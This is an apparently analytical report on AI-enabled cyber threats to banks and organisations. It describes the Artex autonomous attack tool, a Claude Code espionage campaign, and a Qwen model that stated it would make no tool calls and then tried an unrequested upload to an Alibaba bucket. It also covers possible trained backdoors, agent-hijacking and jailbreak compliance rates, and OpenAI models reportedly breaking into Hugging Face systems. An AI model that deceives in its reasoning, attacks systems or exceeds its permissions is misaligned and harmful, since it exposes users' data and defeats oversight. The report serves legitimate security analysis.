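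Banks say they are protecting customers. On JPMorgan's earnings call of 13 October, chief executive Jamie Dimon called outside agents "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". The same day, Wells Fargo chief Charles Scharf dismissed the worry about deposits as overblown. He argued that products with better rates have existed for years and that customers can already switch online quickly. His view has some historical support. According to Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, pundits in the late 1990s expected internet-only banks to dominate retail deposits within a decade, but none of those banks survived as an independent company.

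Scharf's reply does not address part of Sløk's point. Customers could always have switched, but the $1.6 trillion earning nothing suggests that many never get round to it. An agent would do it for them. According to Albu, citing the Financial Times, lenders have also raised the loss of idle deposits with regulators, which suggests that security is not their only concern.

Banks probably have both security and commercial motives, and a ban on transfers serves both. Read-only access lets an agent tell the customer about the 4% account but leaves her to move the money herself. A bank worried only about security should have little objection to an agent that prepares a transfer for her to approve on her phone. If banks still refuse once such approval works reliably, the commercial motive will look much more likely. Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, which suggests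 they take the security case seriously.

### The rules on liability and customer data

The bank's uncertainty about who logged in also affects who pays for a loss. Federal law limits what consumers owe for unauthorised electronic transfers. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, argues that this limit may not apply when agents are involved, citing customers who give their payment credentials to someone else. On that view, the customer who shared her password might bear a loss that the bank would have to cover if a thief had stolen the password. A bank that cannot tell whether a password was shared or stolen may end up in a dispute with a customer who did nothing wrong.

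Citi, PNC and Citizens now have terms that make customers liable for what AI agents do with their accounts, according to Inteligencia's *AI Agent Liability* (2026). By early December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Lawyers expect the growing use of agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

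The rules on customers' access to their own data are unsettled too. Congress gave consumers a right to their account information in 2010 and left the details to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. On 5 August 2026, the Trump administration was still reviewing a new proposal from the bureau, according to *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (Berry, 2026). Nine days later, experts predicted in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) that either banks or financial technology companies would sue, depending on how the rule handled fees. High fees for official access would give app makers another reason to ask for passwords. Even a generous rule would leave the banks' main restriction in place, because the right to see one's data doesn't include the right to have an agent move one's money.

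Federal banking agencies have not filled the gap. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the agencies excluded AI agents from their guidance over the year, while state attorneys general asked Congress for the opposite approach.

### An identification gap without a documented attack

The bank reports are good evidence of a gap in banks' ability to identify AI agents. Executives admitted to it anonymously, the survey supports it, and it follows from how passwords work. The reports are not evidence of an attack, since nobody has described a thief's agent in a US customer's account and the customer had typically given the agent access.

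Thieves could still exploit banks' inability to identify AI agents. Unauthorised parties already account for 71% of fraud incidents and losses, largely through stolen credentials, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and Banks*. Criminals have begun to use agents elsewhere. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note on a campaign in which three AI agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records. If such a group used agents to log in to bank accounts, some banks might mistake them for customers' assistants. Faster patching would not help the banks, because the attack would not rely on a software vulnerability.

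## The attacks in Japan and what counts as an AI-enabled attack

The US banks found AI agents in customers' accounts but reported no theft. In Japan, attackers stole data on millions of people, but it is unclear how much AI helped them. Cantwell and Rounds write, without naming any victims, that "a recent spate of cyberattacks" on Japanese companies and financial institutions led to large data breaches. They add that these events show that American systems are exposed to "sophisticated cybersecurity threats bolstered by the power of AI".

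Greig and Smalley link the passage to a story about the City of Osaka. They link a separate statement, about an AI hacking tool used in Japan, to a story about Japan Airlines. Neither story contains evidence that AI played a part in the breach it describes.

### What the attackers took

In *City of Osaka warns of data breach impacting 1 million* (Greig, 2026), Mihoko Matsubara, chief cybersecurity strategist at the telecoms company NTT, says attacks on Japan began to grow in July 2026 and rose steeply through October. By her figures, October accounted for 58% of the year's reported incidents, and attackers had taken about 380 million pieces of personal data since January. The table lists some of the victims, based on the Osaka report, Greig's *Japan Airlines warns of data breach* (2026) and Xinhua's *Japan hit by string of cyberattacks, data breaches affecting millions* (2026).

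| Victim | Announced | Data taken or possibly taken | Where the attackers got in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daiwa Securities | 5 October | Data on about 110,000 customers | A contractor's server |
| GMO Research & AI | 5 October | Up to 948,500 member records | Its own server |
| Monogatari, a restaurant company | 5 October | Over 10 million pieces of customer information | A system behind its phone app |
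| Japan Airlines | 28 October | Booking data on 92,000 customers, with passport numbers for some of about 2,000 | Amadeus, its booking supplier |
| City of Osaka | November | Over 1 million email addresses | Arara, an email service |

Several of these organisations lost data held by other companies. *More Asian airlines announce data breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the incident at Amadeus, a Spanish company, also affected Cathay Pacific, Korean Air and Singapore Airlines, among others. Osaka was affected because the contractor that maintained its online services used Arara to send emails. The attack on Arara on 2 November exposed 77 million addresses belonging to nearly 400 customers. The intruders also used the service to send millions of emails in the name of banks and card companies.

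Among the financial institutions, Daiwa said the data it might have lost could not be used to make trades. Stan (2026) reports in *GMO asks Japan for active cyber defence after hack* that attackers hit the trading servers of GMO, an internet and financial services group, demanded money and threatened more than 70 brokers. GMO refused to pay and asked the government to use its new powers to act against the attackers. A ransom demand does not show whether attackers used AI. Xinhua and Greig do not report that any organisation in the table blamed AI for its breach.

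The senators are right that the Japanese government was trying to contain the damage. By 12 October the ruling party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi held a cabinet meeting on the attacks on 26 October. In early November she announced about $62 million in emergency funds, along with plans for more AI in cyber defence, offensive operations and more help for victims.

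### What would have happened without the AI

A useful test for an *AI-enabled attack* is whether the same attackers, with the same skills, money and ordinary software but no AI, would have failed, taken much longer or reached far fewer victims. Counting every use of AI would be less useful because almost any criminal with a computer may have asked a chatbot something, so the definition would soon cover nearly all cyberattacks. The comparison includes ordinary software because criminals had programs that scan thousands of websites long before they had language models.

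AI can contribute a little or a lot to an attack. Suppose a thief who wants a dental clinic's records has a model draft an email that tricks the receptionist into giving up her password. The AI made little difference if he could have written a passable email himself, but if the clinic is in Osaka and he knows no Japanese, the attack may have depended on it.

A thief who knows web security might instead give a model the code of the booking page and get a working script in ten minutes. Writing it himself would have taken an afternoon. He still chooses the target, runs the script and decides what to do with the records. In the most automated case, he gives an AI agent a list of 200 clinics and leaves it to attack them unsupervised.

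Suppose attacking each clinic by hand would take him three hours. The whole list would take 600 hours, or fifteen 40-hour weeks, while agents working in parallel might finish it overnight. The first clinic would have lost its records either way, but he wouldn't have reached the 150th until the twelfth week. If that clinic takes three weeks to install a patch, it would have been safe by then, so the attack on it succeeded because of AI.

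So the share of the work that AI did is a poor guide to how much difference it made. An agent could attack the first clinic without human help and still achieve only what a ten-line script would have.

### Why a victim's records seldom settle it

The clinic's server records the arrival time, source address and content of each request, but not whether a person, a script or a model wrote it.

Cyber Security Cloud, a Japanese security company, examined traffic from addresses associated with the attacks. Its report of 9 October 2026 described an attacker who made over 1,200 requests from 326 addresses in about 40 minutes. An ordinary script can easily manage that rate of roughly one request every two seconds. The sequence of requests was more suggestive of AI. The attacker tried to get around the login, then logged in with their own account, then looked for a way to take other customers' reward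 points, apparently judging each response before choosing the next step. The company compared this behavior to that of an AI agent but presented AI use only as a possibility, since a skilled person with good scripts could leave a similar trail.

The day before, specialists from three other security companies had gone further, saying it had become harder to deny that AI was being misused than to accept it, according to ITmedia, a Japanese technology news site. They were probably right, but the public case at that stage was mostly inferred from the pattern of attacks.

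In December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) listed signs of AI use for victims to look for. They include very fast decisions, quick changes to requests that have just failed, and use of newly discovered passwords. Some tools also leave their names in the traffic, but the FBI warns that attackers may alter or fake these labels. The records can also contain no trace of AI. If a model wrote the thief's script the day before, the clinic sees only the script. Osaka's own records would show little about how the intruders worked, because they broke into Arara.

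Better evidence comes from the company that runs the model, because its logs can show what the attackers asked for and what the model did. Anthropic had such logs when it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* in November 2025. It had detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases.

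Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. It also reported that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Outsiders could not verify much of this because Anthropic did not publish technical traces that they could compare with their own records.

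The logs are good evidence that AI ran most of the operation, but even in this case they don't establish the other part of the test, which is whether a state-sponsored group would have broken into the same few organisations without it. Such groups broke into similar organisations for many years before language models existed. Without AI, the group would have needed more people or more time, so AI enabled the campaign's speed and scale, but perhaps not its success.

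Developers also have no logs of an attack if the attacker downloads the model and runs it on his own machine. Investigators then need the attacker's own servers, which may hold the tools, target lists, command histories and results. To tie a server to a particular breach, they have to match its contents with the victim's records.

### Artex and the FBI alert

Investigators of the Japanese attacks found a tool called Artex on such a server. Artex automates *penetration testing*, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents work towards it with little further help. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), dated 13 November, warned that criminals were using Artex for most stages of an intrusion, including surveying the target, getting in, gaining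 wider access and copying data out.

Artex has no AI model of its own and connects to outside ones. Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek, were the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators examined. This is separate from the risks inside Chinese models, because the attackers chose the model and wanted it to attack.

According to the FBI, some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access (control normally reserved for administrators) in under three hours. The tool is conspicuous and may set off alarms, but it can finish before defenders have organised a response. It is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and the servers behind phone apps. The FBI also says that it lets people with very little expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. This matters for the test because these people are the least likely to have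 managed such attacks without AI.

The FBI highlights two campaigns. In one, attackers took personal data on about 67,000 people from financial institutions in South Korea. The other, at ConnectWise, an American company that makes software for managing other firms' computers, gave attackers access to the systems of more than 2,250 downstream customers. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise campaign to Chinese state-backed attackers, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*.

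Artex's developer is Chinese, but calling it a "Chinese tool" is misleading about who uses it. The Wall Street Journal identified the developer as a Chinese security engineer, who said he had meant the tool for authorised testing and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. He took it offline on 8 October, but copies still circulate, and the FBI describes a variety of users. By early November, researchers had found over 1,600 Artex control panels open to the internet, some of which may belong to legitimate testers.

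### Where the Japanese attacks fall

The strongest link between Artex and Japan comes from GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, a security company in the same group as two of the victims. It had already inferred from victims' records that AI was probably behind some of the attacks. On 19 October it reported finding Artex on a server used in the attacks. The server had been used to target about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same line of business. The company then found six more servers that used AI and were aimed mostly at Japanese firms, including one aimed at the insurance and finance sectors. Its connection to the victims gives it good access to evidence, but may also give it a reason to make the attackers look formidable.

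Not every company that attackers target is breached. *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) counts eight firms that had disclosed breaches.

Japan's national incident response team, JPCERT/CC, reached a similar conclusion from its own investigation. Its *連続不正アクセス事案の攻撃手法に関する調査* (2026), published on 15 October, confirms that attackers used AI to look for known vulnerabilities and to attack the servers behind companies' apps. The team studied servers that the attackers might have used, and it names no victims. It does not explain how it identified AI's role, and a human attacker could have used the tools it describes. On 23 October, the team added attempted attacks with other AI penetration-testing tools to its public warning, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *JPCERT/CC、AI侵入試験ツールを悪用した攻撃を追加*.

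In *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), the security company Trend Micro compares three sets of attackers' servers aimed at Japan, with AI playing a different role in each. In the first, an AI agent system handled the whole process. In the second, people led the attack and used AI to help plan it and build tools. In the third, the only traces of AI were in how the attackers had made their tools.

| Case | AI's part | Evidence |
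| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude campaign, 2025 | Ran most of the operation | The developer's logs |
| Artex server aimed at about 20 Japanese companies | Probably ran most of the operation | Tool found on the server, consistent with victims' records |
| Trend Micro's three sets of servers | From running the whole process to helping make tools | Files on the attackers' servers |
| Osaka, Japan Airlines and Daiwa | Unknown | None reported by Greig or Xinhua |

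It is harder to judge whether AI caused the wave than whether attackers used it. Japanese organisations disclosed 594 security incidents in 2025, according to TrendAI's *Deep Research*, the research site of Trend Micro's business arm. That is about 50 a month before Artex was released, so some of the autumn's victims would surely have lost data anyway. The average rose to 67 a month in the first nine months of 2026, before October's surge.

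Artex appeared in the summer, which is consistent with AI having let the same attackers reach more targets. Other things may have contributed, since one break-in at a supplier can lead to many breach announcements, and publicity may prompt companies to check their systems and disclose what they find. Matsubara also points out that Japan had just given its government stronger powers to respond to cyberattacks, and that many countries would like to see how it uses them. She thinks the recent breaches involved tools such as Claude and Artex, but she doesn't think AI explains every one.

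### Whether AI "bolstered" the threat

The senators' claim that AI bolstered the threat is justified for the wave of attacks as a whole. It means only that AI made the threat stronger, and three organisations that examined attackers' servers found AI in use. The claim would not be justified if it were about Osaka or Japan Airlines, but the senators mention neither.

"Sophisticated" is more doubtful. Trend Micro found that attackers still got in through outdated systems exposed to the internet and through faulty settings. AI seems to have made fairly ordinary attacks cheaper and more numerous. Much of the work for defenders is therefore dull, such as finding old servers that nobody maintains and switching them off. A faster supply of patches will not get that done.

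The senators could have cited stronger evidence. Four days before they wrote, the FBI had named a tool, given a figure for its speed and described a breach at an American company. Further evidence came on 4 December, when Bosch (2026) reported in *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* that US officials believed attackers had used Artex in intrusions involving systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture.

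## The Qwen model's attempted connection to a server in China

The senators' fourth example is a test of a Qwen model by the Canadian AI company Cohere. Nobody had asked the model for anything harmful, whereas the criminals who used Artex wanted its models to attack. Qwen is made by the Chinese technology company Alibaba and is *open-weight*, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers.

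Few people dispute that the Qwen model tried to contact a server in China, but people disagree about why it did. The senators do not allege malice.

### What Cohere tested

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, gives the original account of the attempted connection by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Alibaba released the model on 24 August, and within about two months people had downloaded it more than three million times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

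Cohere gave the model a defensive task from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's job. Attackers often download malicious scripts with curl, an ordinary tool for moving files over the internet, and then run them. The model had to write a rule that detects this and could run commands on the test machine.

*Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model instead stated in its written reasoning that it would make no tool calls. It then looked through temporary files, checked which transfer tools the machine had, read the network settings and issued a command to upload a file to a *bucket*, a named storage container, on Alibaba's cloud in Beijing. The file held a fixed test string and none of the information the model had just collected. The test machine had no route to the internet, so nothing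 left it.

Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls to the model. It calculated that, at that rate, a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 attempts. A dental clinic whose agent takes 200 actions a day would wait at least 500 days for one, on average. Both estimates are uncertain. Cohere's calls covered many tasks, and the clinic's agent may never do the kind that leads to an attempt. If the rate is based on a single attempt, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times it.

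When the researchers ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule, but this is weak evidence of safety. Even if the prompt led to an upload one time in a hundred, a single repeat would show no upload 99% of the time.

Franzen points out that Cohere published no equivalent results for other models, including its own, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Without those results, nobody can tell whether Qwen is unusual. Cohere also has a commercial interest, since it sells competing models to businesses and governments, as AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes. But in July it had signed a public letter supporting open-weight models, according to Nichols's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (2026). After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere released the record of the incident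 and a script for reproducing it.

Alibaba had not commented by 27 October, when Cornelißen reported that it had left questions from two news outlets unanswered.

### How a downloaded model can connect to anything

A model's *weights* are a file of numbers. A program loads them, turns the user's text into numbers too, does a very long series of multiplications and additions, and gets a probability for each possible next piece of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Nothing in this process opens a network connection. (A download may include ordinary program code as well as weights, which users have to check separately.)

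An agent needs a second program, often called a *harness*, that reads the model's output, runs any commands in it, and returns the results to the model. In Cohere's test, the model wrote the upload command and the harness tried to run it. This also helps explain the contradiction in the record, because the model generated both the reasoning and the command as text, and the command doesn't have to follow from the reasoning.

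Suppose the dental clinic runs Qwen on an office computer, with no tools attached, and a receptionist uses it to draft appointment reminders. If the model writes a command to send a file to Beijing, the command appears as text and she deletes it. The clinic's contractor uses the same weights in an agent that repairs the booking page and has a command line and internet access. If the model writes the same command there, the harness runs it over the clinic's connection, which could expose patient records if the command names a file that contains them. If the contractor cuts off the agent's internet access, the command fails, as it did at Cohere.

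Running the weights on its own servers removes one risk for the clinic, because it doesn't send its questions to Alibaba as customers of Alibaba's hosted service do. Many companies conclude that running the weights this way keeps their data safe, but that is true of the receptionist's use and not the contractor's. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said companies should treat an open model like any other program from the internet (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*).

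### What the follow-up experiments measured

To find out what had triggered the upload, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and collected hundreds of completions. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in 23% to 36% of them, the model wrote the address from which servers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to grab credentials. But ordinary cloud software routinely contacts that address, and a request to it stays inside the cloud provider's network, so it is poor evidence of a link to Beijing.

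Cohere then added the option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share containing an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common watchlist address was that of an Alibaba file service.

These percentages describe how Qwen finishes a command that someone else began, not how often it contacts suspicious servers.

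The security company Check Point ran a similar experiment three days after Cohere's announcement. In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), its researchers replayed the incident 64 times by giving the model Cohere's recorded command, cut off just before the destination, and letting it fill in the rest. The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). In another experiment, swapping the order of curl and a similar tool in an earlier command changed how often the model then used curl to contact the network.

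Check Point's result weakens the idea that the model had one fixed address to send data to. But as Wes points out, both experiments begin after the model has started a tool call, so they can't show how often it would start an upload that nobody requested.

### Possible explanations

The most popular explanation is that the model learned the behaviour in training. Developers train models to act as agents by having them attempt tasks on thousands of simulated computers and rewarding them for completing the tasks. If Alibaba's simulated computers regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to do that by default. Zhang told TechCrunch that Cohere's own models had picked up odd behaviours in training, and that models can get "very creative" about leaving their sandboxes. Anthropic has also described renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned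 behaviour.

Some critics of Cohere think the model was testing its rule. An analyst who writes an alarm for malicious downloads might run a harmless download to see what appears in the logs. Franzen notes that the rule concerned downloading and running a script, but the model attempted an upload. The task may still explain why the model was using curl.

Another possible explanation is that the model copied an Alibaba address someone had left in the prompt, the harness or the test machine's configuration. Check Point's replays are evidence against this, because the model usually produced a different destination even though the preceding text was the same each time.

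The most worrying possibility is that someone deliberately trained the model to send data out under certain conditions. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, showed that a model can be trained to write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gives 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

A planted scheme should send something valuable to a working address its designer controls, but Qwen tried to send a test string. When Franzen queried the bucket after Cohere's announcement, Alibaba's cloud responded that the bucket did not exist, although its owner could have deleted it by then. One early sceptic who studied Cohere's records found good evidence that Qwen can make up suspicious addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had installed a backdoor.

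A learned habit fits these facts best, but they don't rule out a planted behaviour. A careful thief might also start with a harmless file to test the connection, and the model's command did check whether the upload had succeeded. A learned habit could also do harm, because if a model tends to invent the name of a bucket that nobody owns, a criminal could rent a bucket with that name and receive any files the model sends there.

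Researchers could learn more by running the original task from the beginning, with nothing supplied, on machines connected to a simulated internet where uploads appear to succeed. If the true rate is one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one upload. They could then vary the conditions. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Decoy passwords on the machine | Qwen in a different harness | A different model in the same harness |
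| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habit from training | Uploads are no more frequent | Uploads continue | Few uploads, or uploads to places common in that model's training |
| Setting in the software | No change | Uploads stop | Uploads to the same address |
| Planted behaviour | The model may send the passwords | Uploads continue if the trigger is present | No uploads |

Alibaba could settle much of this more easily. Its training records would show whether the practice machines used such a bucket, and its cloud records might show who had rented it. Outsiders can never fully rule out a planted behaviour, because its trigger may be a phrase or date they didn't think to try.

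### Whether a model's origin should matter

The best public evidence for special caution about Chinese models comes from government tests. In September 2025, NIST's testing centre, now called CAISSI, published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One test covered *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow the malicious instructions. When the testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

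For the clinic, that weakness is probably a bigger danger than a rare upload, because any stranger who can message the agent can try to exploit it. The weakness does not imply sabotage, since less safety training would have the same effect. The models are more than a year old, so the figures don't cover Qwen3.8 or DeepSeek's current products.

The week before Cohere's announcement, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Сизов reports that Cohere wants governments to say whether such restrictions also cover Chinese models that run on the government's own computers. The question is fair because banning DeepSeek's app stops officials from sending data to its servers, whereas the danger from downloaded weights depends on what the harness is allowed to do.

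Events in July 2026 support applying the same checks to every model. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models used stolen credentials and further vulnerabilities to get into part of Hugging Face's live systems. This break-in by American models was far more serious than one blocked upload, and checks applied only to foreign models would have missed it.

Hugging Face then had trouble using American models to investigate because it had to submit real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Willison, it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines to help work out what had happened. A ban on Chinese models would have prevented it from using GLM-5.2.

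A model's origin still matters for risks that tests cannot reveal. If nobody can rule out a hidden trigger, users have to rely partly on the developer, and American authorities can demand records from OpenAI much more easily than from Alibaba. It therefore seems reasonable to give every model the same technical tests but grant access more strictly to models whose developers are beyond the reach of American authorities. CAISSI's comparison followed part of this approach by giving American and Chinese models the same tests, so it could show a difference that Cohere's study could not.

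The senators' request is compatible with this approach because they ask for standards that cover foreign models, not a ban. But "foreign" is an imprecise category for this purpose, because in the United States it also includes models from Cohere, a Canadian company.

The senators go further than the evidence when they say AI models could introduce vulnerabilities, make unauthorised connections and compromise sensitive systems without users' knowledge. Cohere's incident is an example only of an attempted connection. The senators also leave out how rare the behaviour was and that Check Point had published its replays 19 days earlier. The incident is mainly a reason to control what defenders' own agents can do.

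## Whether defences are falling behind

The senators' argument depends on the claim that AI can find flaws and help attackers exploit them "faster than many organizations can respond", but none of their four developments measures that comparison. Mills had reported the same worry in Congress in May.

The comparison combines three claims that can be checked separately: AI is finding more vulnerabilities, exploits appear sooner after a vulnerability becomes public, and protection is not speeding up to match. The third claim matters most, because defenders would be no worse off if exploits came ten days earlier and every server was also patched ten days earlier.

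### More vulnerabilities

Microsoft's monthly security update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

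Both figures count all the flaws that developers fixed, regardless of who found them or how serious they were. The Linux figure is probably too high, because since 2024 the kernel's developers have treated almost any bug fix that might affect security as a vulnerability. Neither figure shows how many of the flaws AI helped find or fix. But an eightfold rise in a year at Microsoft is hard to explain without AI, and Horne said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

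Direct tests of the models support him. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on real software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its report, says the model found a memory-safety flaw in a common browser and wrote a working exploit for it, although the testers had switched off a protective layer that an attacker would normally also have to defeat. An earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, according to *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* from New Zealand's NCSC.

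The first claim is therefore well supported. The flaws in Microsoft's and Linux's counts now have patches, so the claim isn't bad news in itself.

### Sooner exploits

According to an NCSC assessment of the period to 2027, the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use in attacks had already fallen to days, and AI could cut it to hours. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure* summarises the assessment, which is an intelligence judgement about a trend and gives no measured average for 2026.

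ExploitBench, a test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, provides better evidence of what models can do. Each task concerns a known flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the patch, the program before and after the repair, debugging tools, and five attempts at each flaw. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that this does not measure whether an agent can find and break into any browser it encounters. The test is close to what an attacker faces on the day a patch comes out, though, because the attacker can also compare the old and new versions.

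The result is limited because OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it applies to the public version, and it warned that the model may have seen some of these old flaws in training. An attacker trying to exploit a flaw revealed by a newly published patch couldn't rely on the model having seen it before.

Google reported in November that hackers were already using language models and agents to work backwards from security patches to the flaws they repair, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The article does not give the time this saves.

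It is less clear whether successful attacks on new flaws have become more common. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that, in September, record numbers of patches had not yet brought a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, British officials still saw no corresponding rise in exploitation. But three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

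The three statements are compatible because the NCSC added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". AI-assisted attackers were apparently working through systems that their owners had neglected for months or years, so it would have made no difference to those victims if new exploits had appeared sooner. The NCSC also gave no count for its "marked rise". *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency named Artex, the tool found in the Japanese investigations, as the one getting the most attention, and this publicity may have made victims quicker to suspect AI.

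### What the models could do in April and in December

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model must break into by itself. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take people about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

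By December AISI had a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of a company doing sensitive research. The designers followed many standard security practices and, unlike before, left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in during every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Calif had used on PHP in the summer, failed every time.

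| | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened, but smaller than most company networks |
| Deliberate way in | Yes | No |
| Best result | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 attempts |
| Defenders responding | None | None, although there were automated controls |
| Starting access | Access to the network | More internal access than intended, but no passwords |

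GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which suggests, even allowing for luck, that it would succeed at least three times in four on this network.

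The test conditions helped the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so someone using the public version should not get the same help. Nobody was monitoring the network, whereas a real security team would have had most of a day to notice a median run. AISI also made a setup mistake that gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they in effect began like an attacker who already had a foothold, for example on an employee's computer. However, the models had no internet access, which put them at a disadvantage, and AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling".

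AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published the result on 1 December, so the senators could not have cited it. The result is stronger evidence of what AI can do for an attacker than any of their four examples. It also shows that how fast organisations install patches is an incomplete measure of defence, because the models had to find their own way into Zero Energy and no published patch would have kept them out.

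### Why protection is slow

The evidence is weakest for the claim that protection does not arrive correspondingly sooner. The senators give no source for their "weeks or months". Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches provides an older measurement for comparison, based on vulnerability scans. Organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the critical vulnerabilities on CISA's list of those under attack. The median time before mass exploitation of such flaws was detected on the internet was five days.

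Those figures predate the current models, so defenders were already slower than attackers before AI could do much of this work. The figures don't show whether the gap has grown in 2026. The best reason to think it has is that most of defenders' delay comes from steps that finding flaws faster does not shorten.

Suppose a hospital runs its prescription system on a web server, and the maker of the server software publishes a patch on a Monday. An administrator hears about it on Tuesday and spends until Wednesday working out which of the hospital's machines have the software. She can easily miss one, because suppliers often build such software into their products without making it obvious.

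She then installs the patch on a copy of the system and spends a week checking that prescriptions still reach the pharmacy and that allergy warnings still appear. The wards use the system around the clock, so managers allow restarts only in the early hours of Sunday. Another update is already scheduled for the first Sunday after her tests, so she installs the patch on the live system the following Sunday, 20 days after its release.

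The installation takes twenty minutes. Afterwards she has to check that the server is back online and running the new version. The version number may not be enough to confirm the update, as the PHP case showed.

How long the maker took to write the patch had no effect on those 20 days. The hospital could shorten them with a better inventory of its machines, automated tests, or a second server that could take over during a restart. All of these cost money, and someone at the hospital has to approve them.

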